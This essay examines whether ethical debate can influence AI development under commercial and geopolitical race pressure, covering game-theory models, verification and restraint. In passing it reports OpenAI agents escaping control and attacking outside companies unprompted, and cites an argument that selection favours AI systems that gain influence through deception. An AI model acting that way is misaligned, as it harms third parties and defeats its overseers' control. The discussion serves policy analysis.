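# Can ethical debate influence AI development under competitive pressure? The arguments and the historical record

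## What it would mean for ethical debate to influence a technology

Companies compete to build artificial intelligence (AI), and governments increasingly treat it as a contest between nations. Scientists, employees, campaigners, philosophers, officials and voters also take part in an ethical debate, meaning public or professional argument about whether and how people ought to build or use the technology. People disagree about whether these arguments can change what companies and states do when holding back might mean losing to a rival. They asked the same question about weapons, factories and aircraft long before AI.

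The question was unusual in 2026 because the people who run AI companies were making the moral argument themselves. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI development might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. The signatories included Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI. They wrote that "intense competitive pressure" discourages any one company or country from slowing down by itself. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, voiced similar fears in November, Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, implied that Altman himself could do something about them.

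How fair that is depends on what it would cost Altman to act on his fears while everyone else carried on.

### The cost of holding back

Competitive pressure is the loss of profit, security or standing that an actor expects if it holds back while its rivals do not. Which of these it stands to lose depends on the kind of competition.

The motive in commercial competition is mostly profit. Martin (2026), in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and that AI stocks fell in the week the companies' leaders called for a slowdown. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman also defend commercial rivalry on ethical grounds. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), they credit it with driving progress, giving people choice and helping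 to prevent a concentration of power.

Military competition puts security at stake, which is much harder to ask anyone to give up. According to Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, private investment in defence companies passed $48 billion in 2025, and large funding rounds for AI and autonomous drone firms accounted for much of the growth.

Scientists compete for priority, the credit for publishing first. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) measured how this competition affects the quality of research. In their model, a scientist who spends longer on a result improves it but runs a greater risk that someone else will publish it first. They tested the model on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures with objective quality scores. The most promising structures attracted the most competition, and scientists finished them faster but at lower quality.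 The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs made them care less about publishing first. Hill and Stein estimated the cost of improving the poor structures at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. Priority matters in AI as well. Samoilova (2026) reported in the Russian science magazine *N + 1* that in October 2026 models from OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted the same famous conjecture in computer science at the same time.

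Most of the leading AI companies are American, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. Meta and Amazon also compete. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared the models available to the public on 3 December 2026 and ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first. The best model that anyone can download and run, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that an Anthropic model had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best downloadable American model, was 177 days behind. Companies may have better private models, but if the public figures are any guide, a leader that stopped improving for three months would lose roughly its whole lead over Kimi's makers if they kept up their pace.

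The United States and China may not be in a single AI race. President Trump declared in July 2025 that America was going to win "the AI race" (Axios, *AI's global race in the dark*, 2025). But Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) contrasts the American fixation on general AI, meaning systems that match people at most mental work, with several different Chinese efforts. Späth's *The Great AI Game* (2026) likewise finds two separate contests with different rules and stakes. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage arguing that the actual race to general AI is mainly among companies based in the United States. The difference affects what could be done, because American law can regulate a race among American companies, but a race between states would need an agreement between them.

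The word "expects" adds a further complication, because an actor can feel competitive pressure from a rival who is not competing. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), China may feel compelled to race if the story of a race takes hold, even if it is not racing now. So some discussion of AI can increase the competitive pressure that ethical debate is supposed to overcome.

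### Why people who agree may still not act

When the front row at a football match stands up to see better, the row behind has to stand to see anything, and soon everyone is standing, with sore legs and much the same view as before. Nearly all of them would prefer that everyone sat, but nobody sits down alone because they would see only the backs of the people in front.

This is a collective action problem, in which all the members of a group would be better off if everyone held back, but each loses by holding back alone. A spectator who stands while complaining that others are standing is not necessarily a hypocrite, and the same is true of Altman. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the labs' situation a prisoner's dilemma, the best-known version of this problem in game theory. According to Martin, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants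 to slow down without some assurance that the other would not take advantage.

If that description is right, convincing each company separately will not be enough. They could all accept the moral argument and carry on as before, each waiting for the others, because none has a reason to believe that the others will stop too.

Competitive pressure may not be what stops every developer from holding back, though. Some technology leaders bristled at the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). Someone who sees no danger doesn't want the whole industry to hold back, and the obstacle in that case is disagreement, which argument might shift. Companies also sometimes hold back alone despite the competitive disadvantage. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 "at a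 real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

### Five things a debate can change

To ask whether debate "influences" a technology is to run together at least five questions.

- Whether anyone builds it at all: Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, than lose control of it, as Constantin reported.
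- When it arrives: Anthropic put off the main training of its next model from November 2026 to January, according to Landymore.
- What safeguards come with it: Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic to giving outside assessors "employee-like access" so that they can check its safety practices.
- What people use it for: a government could let its army plan supply routes with AI and forbid the army to let AI choose targets.
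- Who controls it: Amodei has also said that a small group of AI leaders, himself included, should not be in charge of the technology's future, as Rogelberg (2026), in *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'*, reported.

Many disputes about the power of ethics come from mixing these up. One person says that debate cannot stop AI, meaning that somebody will build it, and another answers that debate matters, thinking of what hospitals, police forces and armies are allowed to do with it. Both can be right. Martin describes a "collective fatalism" in the industry, a belief that if a technology is possible, somebody will sooner or later invent it. If that is true, the technology will exist one day, but the decade in which it arrives, the precautions around it, its permitted uses and its owners are still undecided.

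In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, yet insists that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build and govern AI. Someone who thinks that nobody should ever build superintelligence would still count it as a defeat if superintelligence were developed more slowly and with better safeguards, while Amodei would count that as most of what argument could hope to achieve. Any judgment about a debate's influence therefore has to specify which change the debaters wanted.

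The five also affect one another. A long enough delay amounts to a ban. Safeguards can change who is in control, which is the core of one objection to Amodei's proposals. David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, calls the proposals "regulatory capture", meaning rules that giant companies can afford and start-ups cannot. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports this charge and a reply from safety advocates, who have long held that small models carry their own risks, especially models that users can download and alter.

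### How an argument reaches a decision

Ethical debate can influence a technology most directly by changing the mind of someone who already has the power to decide. Amodei writes that slowing AI made little sense when people proposed it in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much about safety from them. By September 2026 he had changed his mind. He gives two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had attacked outside companies without being told to. Critics had argued for years that such events would happen, and their arguments probably helped him see what the events meant, but it is hard to say how much they contributed to his change of mind.

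Beliefs about rivals influence a technology in the same way. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* reproduces a journalist's recollection of private conversations with President Biden's senior officials. In that account, the officials worried about ethics, misinformation and lost jobs, but they also made it clear that they calculated every move to keep China from getting there first.

Skilled workers can put pressure on a company by refusing to work there. Few people know how to build the most capable models, and a company that repels them cannot entirely solve that problem with money. Amodei describes a gentler form of this pressure. When recruits choose Anthropic for some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says that after a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He offers no figures and runs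 the company that gains from the story, but the mechanism is plausible. Signing a statement puts far less pressure on an employer than resigning does. VandeHei and Allen report that some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop training new models altogether, but both companies still train them.

Consumers and investors can take their money elsewhere. Amodei thinks customers sometimes push companies towards better practice, as recruits do. Investors currently seem to push harder the other way. According to an estimate in Axios' report on the prisoner's dilemma, about 40 percent of the stock market depends on belief in AI's growth, which gives many people a stake in that growth being fast.

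Voters act through law, which, unlike persuasion, binds every company in a country at once, so a company that obeys doesn't fall behind its domestic rivals. For this reason Amodei said, in a remark VandeHei and Allen quote, that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". But a national law applies only within that country's borders, and opponents of regulation use this limit in their arguments. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was "to outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites the line as typical, and accuses officials and companies of using the language of national security strategically, to fend off rules they would dislike anyway.

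States also have norms, which are shared expectations about what a decent government does. Norms can work without a court because a state that breaks them loses standing. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, tried to start one in November 2026 by calling for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, endorsed the call, according to VandeHei and Allen. But a norm exists only once governments expect each other to follow it, and an endorsement from a company does not establish that expectation.

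### Telling influence from coincidence

The counterfactual influence of a debate is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. This is much harder to show than that the debate took place. When protesters demand a limit and a government or company later adopts one, the order of events proves little. The government or company may have adopted the limit anyway, or some other event may have led to both the protest and the limit.

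For example, the employees' statement appeared in July 2026 and OpenAI paused some of its training that summer, but the timing alone doesn't show that the debate influenced the pause. Altman says the escape of OpenAI's own agents forced it, and Axios attributes the momentum behind the statement to alarming disclosures of the same sort. If both accounts are right, such incidents explain much of both the pause and the statement. The debate might still have mattered by making OpenAI's leaders quicker to treat an accident as a reason to stop.

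Anthropic's postponed training run looks like a better candidate. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its makers intend, and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. He added that no particular security incident had prompted the delay, as Landymore reports. Leaders' stated reasons are evidence of their motives, but they also serve as publicity. Theft of the weights would be a commercial disaster too, so a company with no ethical worries might have delayed for that reason alone.

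Hill and Stein could compare scientists who raced for priority with others who had less reason to. The history of a technology seldom provides such a comparison group, because there is only one world, which either adopted the weapon or aircraft or did not. The practical substitute is to look for other explanations of restraint, which means delaying, limiting or forgoing a technology that an actor could pursue and has reason to want, and check whether they fit the evidence. Three explanations other than ethical debate come up repeatedly.

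An abandoned technology may have been useless. Generals who gave up a weapon because it did not work showed no restraint. Evidence of whether a weapon was useful includes whether they were still buying, testing or asking for it shortly before they gave it up, and whether anyone the debate did not reach found a use for it.

A project that critics opposed may have ended because it cost too much. This happens to many projects, and the critics then tend to claim the victory. If cost was the real reason, the project should come back when it gets cheaper or when someone richer takes an interest.

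Fear of retaliation, rather than ethical debate, may have held people back. A state that leaves a weapon unused because its enemy has the same one is acting from prudence and needs no moral argument. If the same state used the weapon against enemies who could not retaliate, deterrence explains its restraint elsewhere better than conscience does.

Ethical debate may still have had influence when one of these causes was at work, because debate can create them. Campaigners can make a project expensive by suing or by driving away its customers. Public horror can make a threat of retaliation more believable, because a government with outraged voters will find it harder to leave an attack unanswered. So it also matters when the cost or the threat appeared. If a project was already unaffordable before anyone objected, the objectors probably changed little, but if their lawsuits and boycotts made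 it expensive, that expense is part of their influence.

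## The argument that competition overrides ethics, premise by premise

Anyone who proposes slowing AI down soon hears that somebody else will build it anyway. That reply is short for the override argument, the claim that competitive pressure makes ethical debate unable to change what people develop. In full, it has five premises:

1. The technology gives a decisive advantage to whoever has it first.
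2. Rivals can build it, and they will.
3. An actor that holds back alone therefore pays a high price and prevents little.
4. Rivals cannot agree to hold back together, because nobody could verify or enforce the agreement.
5. Actors that hold back lose influence to actors that do not.

The conclusion is that ethical debate cannot change what companies and states build.

### Where the argument comes from

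The argument is easiest to understand as a reply to people like Bill Joy. Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, warned in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000) that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics might produce things that copy themselves and escape human control. He called for "relinquishment", meaning that people should stop developing the most dangerous technologies and pursuing some of the knowledge behind them. He expected verifying compliance to be difficult but possible, and thought it could build on earlier work on biological weapons.

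The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the opposing view a precise form, the technological completion conjecture. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he states that if scientific and technological work does not effectively cease, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture is weaker than it first looks because it sets no dates and concerns capabilities rather than particular technologies. People could obtain cheap power, for example, without ever building a particular kind of reactor. Bostrom himself argues that if dangerous and protective inventions will probably all arrive, it makes sense to slow the dangerous ones and speed up the protective ones so that the protection comes first.

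Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later joined Google DeepMind, proposed a mechanism that would push people towards completing the list in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic, or by competition, and that human choice alters its course little. Scholars mostly use the term to dismiss one another's claims, but Dafoe thought the view had some merit. In his account, societies adopt technologies for many reasons, and economic and military competition then weeds out the societies that chose badly. He described the same mechanism in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a charity that runs a podcast on global problems. When a technology gives one group an advantage, that group puts pressure on all the others, which must adopt the technology or lose their resources.

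Japan is the standard example. Its rulers had limited technology for centuries when the American commodore Matthew Perry sailed into Tokyo Bay in 1853 with steam-powered warships. The United States forced the country to open to trade, and within 15 years Japan was rapidly modernizing to catch up. The restraint failed, but it had lasted until a much stronger power challenged it.

Dafoe accounts for this by treating determinism as a matter of scale. Competition can seem to determine the outcome over centuries and across many societies, while the choices of engineers, officials and campaigners are easy to see over ten years in a single industry. Both descriptions can be right. Most of the ethical debate about AI concerns the next few years, which is closer to the scale at which people's choices are visible, although selection also works faster where competition is fierce.

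Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, applies the idea to AI systems themselves in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argues that companies and armies will keep and copy whichever systems help them most against their rivals. He expects this to favour systems that are good at gaining influence, including by deception, whatever their original designers intended.

Believing in determinism also has political effects, because citizens who think a technology is unavoidable have little reason to argue or vote about it. In a paper on Silicon Valley's ideal of "permissionless innovation", Dotson (2015) notes that scholars have long recognised an antidemocratic slant in determinism.

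### What the premises leave open

Someone could accept all five premises and still reject the conclusion for much of what debate can change, because the five kinds of influence differ in what must be true for competition to block them.

| What debate might change | What must be true for competition to prevent the change |
|---|---|
| Whether anyone builds the technology | At least one capable rival will carry on, and no agreement can stop it |
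| When it arrives | The rivals who carry on are so close behind that the date hardly moves |
| What safeguards come with it | The safeguards cost enough time or performance to lose the race |
| What people use it for | The forbidden use is one that gives an edge over rivals |
| Who controls it | Only the present owners can keep up with rivals |

The premises bear most directly on whether anyone builds the technology at all. To count against safeguards, the argument also needs the premise that licensing, safety testing and disclosure slow developers down enough to matter. Its supporters seldom state this premise, which *Mutually Assured Deregulation* calls the "low drag" assumption. The paper's author, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, thinks that well-designed rules often help innovation. Much of the research behind that view concerns environmental regulation, so it is only indirect evidence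 about AI. Still, anyone who invokes competition against a particular safeguard should be able to estimate how much delay it would cause, since a two-week test would not erase a company's three-month lead.

Competitive pressure varies even more between uses of AI. A country can ban facial recognition in its schools without losing any military advantage, but an army that forbids AI to select targets may lose a great deal, because that use is itself a military advantage. Control of a leading AI company could pass between its founders, its shareholders and a public body, and the company could still keep up with its rivals so long as the change did not slow its work.

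### Does the first to arrive win?

Arbel and Tokson (2026) object in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that AI competition, unlike the race to the moon, has no finish line. A country that took the lead would have to keep advancing every year to stay ahead. To make a temporary lead permanent, they argue, the United States would have to conquer China, destroy its ability to do AI research, or threaten it with annihilation.

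Leads in AI are also hard to keep because knowledge leaks. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and said little about how it worked. Competitors could still see from the release that the approach was worth pursuing, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own reasoning model. Companies can also train a model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing this with its models, through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

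Measurements support this view. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports that on one public ranking the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power. Those figures are old, but the gap of about three months that Raschka measured in December 2026 is hardly decisive either.

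Arbel and Tokson concede that a few countries have kept technological leads for decades, in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips, but they answer that those leads depend on factories and practical expertise, which rivals cannot download. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building better ones, is a more serious problem for their argument. If each generation of models speeds up the next, a three-month lead could widen instead of closing. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns, with shortages of hardware and electricity slowing the leader while others enter the same cycle. The small gap between publicly released models cannot settle the question, because a widening lead would probably appear first in models that companies had not released.

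Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, raises a different objection, that AI nobody can control is not worth winning. If weapons cost one unit and a country that alone has them takes the ten units its neighbour owns, each country is better off arming, whatever the other does. But if both countries are destroyed when either one arms, a country that arms loses everything it has plus the cost of the weapons, so it has no reason to arm even if its neighbour is about to. Grace calls this second case a "suicide race" and thinks AI may be closer to it than to an ordinary arms race.

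This argument persuades only people who already believe AI is that dangerous. Someone who puts the risk of disaster at 1 percent still sees a prize, and even officials who put it much higher might take the risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Hendrycks and two co-authors, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials could accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. So the value of the prize depends partly on what people believe about the danger, and scientific and ethical debate can change those beliefs.

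A false belief that AI will give one country a dramatic advantage can also do harm. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, accept that AI may never let the United States shift the balance of power dramatically in its favour, but its adversaries may take extreme preventive action if they think it could. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could make itself safer by showing that it would use powerful AI with restraint.

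### Will rivals build it anyway?

Grace uses penicillin to show how weak economic forces can be, even when the potential reward is huge. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Grace suspects that people who worry about AI treat any pressure, however small, as irresistible, and so dismiss any obstacle short of a total block. Grace also lists valuable technologies that people have held back for safety or ethical reasons.

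Private investors put $109 billion into AI in the United States in 2024 and $9.3 billion in China, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. The example of the neglected mould therefore can't show that rivals will lose interest in AI. It does show that a financial incentive can be stronger or weaker. Laws, stigma and staff shortages also vary in strength, and each can offset part of that incentive.

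Whether the rivals want the same thing is a separate question, but Chinese leaders do want to compete. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI was a strategic technology and urged officials to master advanced chips and basic software. Two years earlier, Beijing had dropped a plan to license all generative AI services in advance, while keeping its security assessments and strict content rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* interprets this as a narrower Chinese version of the American habit of loosening rules to stay ahead.

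There is much less evidence that China is racing to build superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and no public sign that China is trying to build superintelligence before the United States. American behaviour is inconsistent too, since Washington has let Nvidia sell powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Outsiders cannot see Beijing's internal deliberations, so a secret programme is possible. On the public evidence, China is competing hard in both the AI industry and military AI, which fits the several different Chinese efforts that Brookings describes.

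Two governments that are not pursuing the same goal can reach a deal more easily, which weakens the claim that rivals will build it anyway. But Chinese companies came within about three months of the American frontier without any visible national push towards superintelligence, so ordinary commercial competition may be enough to bring them there.

Some of the competitive pressure comes from describing AI development as a race. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh separated the dangers of this description from the dangers of an actual race. The description alone can encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make governments suspicious of each other. Arbel and Tokson explain how it could become self-fulfilling. One government invests heavily because it believes it is in a race, the other takes the investment as a sign of hostile intent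 and responds, and the first takes that response as proof that it was right. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's later conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

Many of those who promote this argument have something to gain. In submissions to the US government in March 2025, OpenAI argued that state rules could undermine national security, and Google asked for a federal law to override state laws on the most capable models. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites both, along with an example from before the AI boom. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 Senate testimony included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. If companies use the same warning against privacy rules, competition law and AI safety laws, the warning is weak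 evidence about AI. A self-interested warning can still be true, though, and DeepSeek's models show that Chinese companies do compete in AI.

### What one actor's delay buys

Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes two ways a developer can hold back alone. It can "burn a lead", slowing down only as long as it stays ahead, or it can drop out and let others pass. Carlsmith works at Anthropic, which has a stake in the subject, but writes in a personal capacity.

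A company that uses up its lead by slowing down gives up little, but it gains only as much time as the lead allows. At the end of 2026 that was about three months against Chinese followers, and less against American rivals. A company that drops out can spend as long as it likes on its own safety research, but everyone else's work continues, along with the risks that made it stop. The override argument is therefore roughly right about unilateral restraint.

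The argument goes wrong if it treats a short delay as worthless. Carlsmith weighs delay using assumptions that favour speed. About 0.75 percent of the world's people die each year. Suppose that safe superintelligence would end all those deaths. Each living person would then have about a 0.75 percent chance of dying during a year's delay. The delay is still worthwhile for them if the year's safety work lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by more than about 0.75 percentage points. For civilisation as a whole, a smaller reduction would justify the delay, because Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of some other existential catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, at about 0.1 percent.

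Those thresholds are easy to meet if the danger is considerable and researchers are making progress. If a year of work cut the risk from 20 percent to 18 percent, waiting would be worth it on either measure. The case for waiting depends on how fast the risk falls, and it may fall slowly once the easy problems are solved. Bostrom, whose 2026 analysis Carlsmith discusses, considered only the interests of people now alive and concluded that a slowdown of a few years at most would usually serve them. Carlsmith gives more weight to future generations and would accept a longer one. All of this assumes that everyone slows down together. A pause by a single company would bring a small fraction of the benefit.

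Because knowledge leaks, that fraction is larger than the override argument implies. If followers catch up partly by copying, a leader that pauses also stops giving them new things to copy. Arbel and Tokson similarly argue that the faster America develops advanced AI, the sooner China will have it. A paused leader would still lose ground to rivals that can innovate on their own, as DeepSeek has shown it can.

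A company that holds back to work on safety can also make its rivals safer. Grace built a simple model in which each of two developers divides its effort between capability and safety, and half the value of one's safety work carries over to the other. In one version, uncontrolled AI has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom and the rival spends nothing on safety. The best choice is still to spend everything on safety, even though this reduces one's own chance of finishing first from 50 percent to zero, because a rival with half the safety work done is much less dangerous than a rival with none. Grace doesn't claim much for the model, and different numbers give different answers, but it shows that racing can be a mistake even against a rival who races.

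### Can rivals check on each other?

The claim that rivals cannot verify or enforce an agreement is weakest inside a single country, where governments routinely inspect competing companies. Carlsmith imagines a law under which an AI company must convince a neutral regulator that its next step is safe. The regulator would keep each company's secrets, and the companies would go on competing. Aviation works in much the same way, with an authority that certifies aircraft but doesn't build them. Regulators can be incompetent or captured by industry, but voters and legislators know how to argue about those failures.

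Experts seem to think ordinary measures of this kind would help. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading each other's reasons. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries assessed 24 risks from AI, each rating only those they knew about. They spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses within five years.

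The experts rated "competitive dynamics", the risk that a race leads companies or states to release unsafe systems, 3.49 out of 5 for severity, level with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks at the top of the list. They gave it a 16.6 percent chance (margin of error 12.0 to 21.6 percent) of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as before, and a 7 percent chance if they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

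The absolute figures may be too high. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher odds than skilled forecasters do. Also, 79 percent of the panel came from Europe or North America. But alarm does not explain why the estimate for competition fell by more than half, while the estimates for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks fell from about 21 percent to 12. So the experts regard racing as a severe risk that can be reduced. However, they were told to assume that the efforts would happen, and were not asked how likely competition was to prevent them.

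Rival countries have no regulator that they both trust, and most proposals for verification start with computing power. Training the most capable models takes huge numbers of specialised chips. Only a few companies, notably TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands, make these chips or the equipment used to produce them, and the data centres use too much electricity to hide easily. Carlsmith lists technical tools that the physicist Anthony Aguirre discussed in 2025, including chips that report their location, chips that connect only to approved partners, limits on how fast systems run, and hardware that can prove what training it has carried out. Inspections and declarations, which arms control has used for decades, could supplement these tools.

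Several groups have drafted agreements based on such ideas. In 2025 Scher and colleagues proposed a treaty to halt further progress, on the assumption that the United States and China would both support it. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, published in July 2026, describes a slowdown instead. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo about the plan, point out that even this slowdown would feel faster than any period in human history, with only 8 percent of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s. None of these proposals has yet been tested against a government that was trying to cheat.

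Algorithms are harder to check, because a small team can improve them without building anything that a satellite could photograph. Carlsmith uses an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If the leaders stopped and everyone else's algorithms kept improving at that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leaders' computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Progress might slow during a pause, since researchers need computing power for their experiments, or it might accelerate if AI systems did the research.

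Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could probably be confident for at least a few years, but not for decades, that nobody was building AI capable of ending the world. That makes timing important. *The Closing Window* (2026) examines which developments could leave governments unable to restrain AI by the time they want to. By Carlsmith's calculations, steadily improving algorithms would be one of them.

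If an agreement lets development resume once it is safe, somebody also has to judge whether the next model is safe, and that may mean studying the secrets of the company that built it. American officials would probably assume that any Chinese inspector was sending those secrets home, and Chinese officials would assume the same of Americans. A permanent ban would avoid this problem, but fewer governments would sign one. Ruling out secret research on algorithms would also require monitoring so intrusive that Carlsmith worries about who would control it. These are good reasons to doubt that a verification scheme could be both complete and tolerable.

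How complete an agreement needs to be depends on why the parties might cheat. In a prisoner's dilemma, the model that Axios applied to the AI companies, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so an agreement will hold only if it leaves no room to cheat. Carlsmith gives a hypothetical example of a different situation, in which the risk of human extinction is 50 percent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if your rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. You should race if your rival is racing, but if your rival is waiting, racing would raise the risk from 10 percent to 50, and most people would not think winning was worth that.

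Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can bring down a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Each will stay if he trusts the others to. In a stag hunt, an agreement has to give each side enough reason to trust the others, and imperfect verification can do that. But a government that thinks the danger is imaginary will race whatever its rival does, so persuading it that the danger is real can reduce the amount of verification needed.

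### Does a cautious actor keep its influence by racing?

Many people who fear AI build it anyway, and their main justification is that those who hold back lose influence. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Dario Amodei argued in testimony to Congress in 2023 that a pause in American development would hand power to adversaries with different values. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that if the United States had a healthy lead, it could "cash in" part of it for safety at the critical moment.

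Leading companies do sometimes give up some of their lead. OpenAI's pause and Anthropic's postponed training run in 2026 are examples, and both companies needed a lead to do this. The pressure that Amodei says recruits put on other companies also depends on the best researchers wanting to work at Anthropic, and it would be harder to attract them if the company were far behind the frontier.

But staying in the race also has drawbacks. Each advance by a cautious company gives less cautious rivals something to copy, so the company may be helping to create the pressure it cites as its reason for continuing. Competition can also weaken the caution that made the company worth keeping in the race. Google promised in 2018 not to use AI for weapons and had dropped the promise by early 2025. Nobody can predict how far a company will still follow its principles when the critical moment comes, and its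 leaders are badly placed to judge.

Organizations that aren't racing to build AI can also influence those that are. ASML trains no frontier models, but every company that does depends on chips made with its machines. Regulators, courts and large customers can also impose terms on AI companies. Grace argues similarly about countries that if only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, then China is in a strong position to propose that both slow down, and people who want that outcome should talk to the Chinese government as well as the American one.

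Dafoe and Hendrycks are right that competition removes actors who fall too far behind. But what counts as falling behind depends on the rules of the competition. If a law makes companies pay for the damage their systems cause, a reckless company can go bankrupt while a careful one survives.

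## Models and experiments on racing and safety

Whether a company has reason to race against a careful rival depends on what it expects to gain by winning and how dangerous it thinks racing is. Researchers have built models that quantify both factors, and two of these researchers have observed several hundred people playing such a race.

### A race between two companies

Suppose two companies are trying to build the first general AI. Each decides once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to work carefully or to race. The winner earns 100. The loser earns 20, because it can still use the winner's technology. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning, but a company that races against a careful rival wins 80 percent of the time. If either company races, there is also a chance of a disaster in which each would lose 200. Both companies put that chance at 5 percent,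 so each expects an average loss of 10 from the risk.

The numbers are only illustrative. The set-up follows a model of two competing countries in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025). Each cell gives company A's expected payoff, then company B's.

| Disaster risk of 5 percent | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 60, 60 | 26, 74 |
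| A races | 74, 26 | 50, 50 |

Company A does better by racing whatever B does, because it expects 74 rather than 60 if B is careful and 50 rather than 26 if B races. The same is true of B, so both race and expect 50 each, although they could have had 60 each by being careful. People usually have this prisoner's dilemma in mind when they talk about an AI race.

Now suppose both companies come to believe that the chance of disaster is 15 percent, and nothing else in the model changes. The expected loss from racing rises from 10 to 30, so winning an unsafe race is worth 70 instead of 90.

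| Disaster risk of 15 percent | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 60, 60 | 6, 54 |
| A races | 54, 6 | 30, 30 |

A now prefers to be careful if B is careful (60 versus 54) but still prefers to race if B races (30 versus 6), so the game has changed from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt.

A company gains by racing against a careful rival only if (0.5 − *x*)(*F* − *S*) is greater than *c*, where *F* and *S* are the payoffs for coming first and second, *x* is the chance that a careful company beats a racing one, and *c* is the expected loss from disaster. In the example, the left side is 0.3 × 80, or 24, so the dilemma ends once the companies think the chance of disaster is above 12 percent. Nobody can measure these quantities precisely for real companies, so only the order of the payoffs deserves much weight, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) cautions about its own tables.

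### What persuasion can do without an enforcer

The first table became the second because the companies changed their minds about the risk, without any treaty or regulator. Evidence and argument can produce that change. An argument that the prize is smaller than it looks would have the same effect. If coming first were worth 50 instead of 100, a company that raced against a careful rival would gain 9 and lose 10, even with the disaster risk still at 5 percent.

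Moral concern can have the same effect even if nobody's beliefs change. Suppose the disaster would also cause the public 2,000 in damage. A company that gives the public's losses a fifth of the weight of its own would count the disaster as a loss of 600, instead of the 200 it would count if it ignored the public. This raises its expected cost of racing from 10 to 30, which is the situation in the second table.

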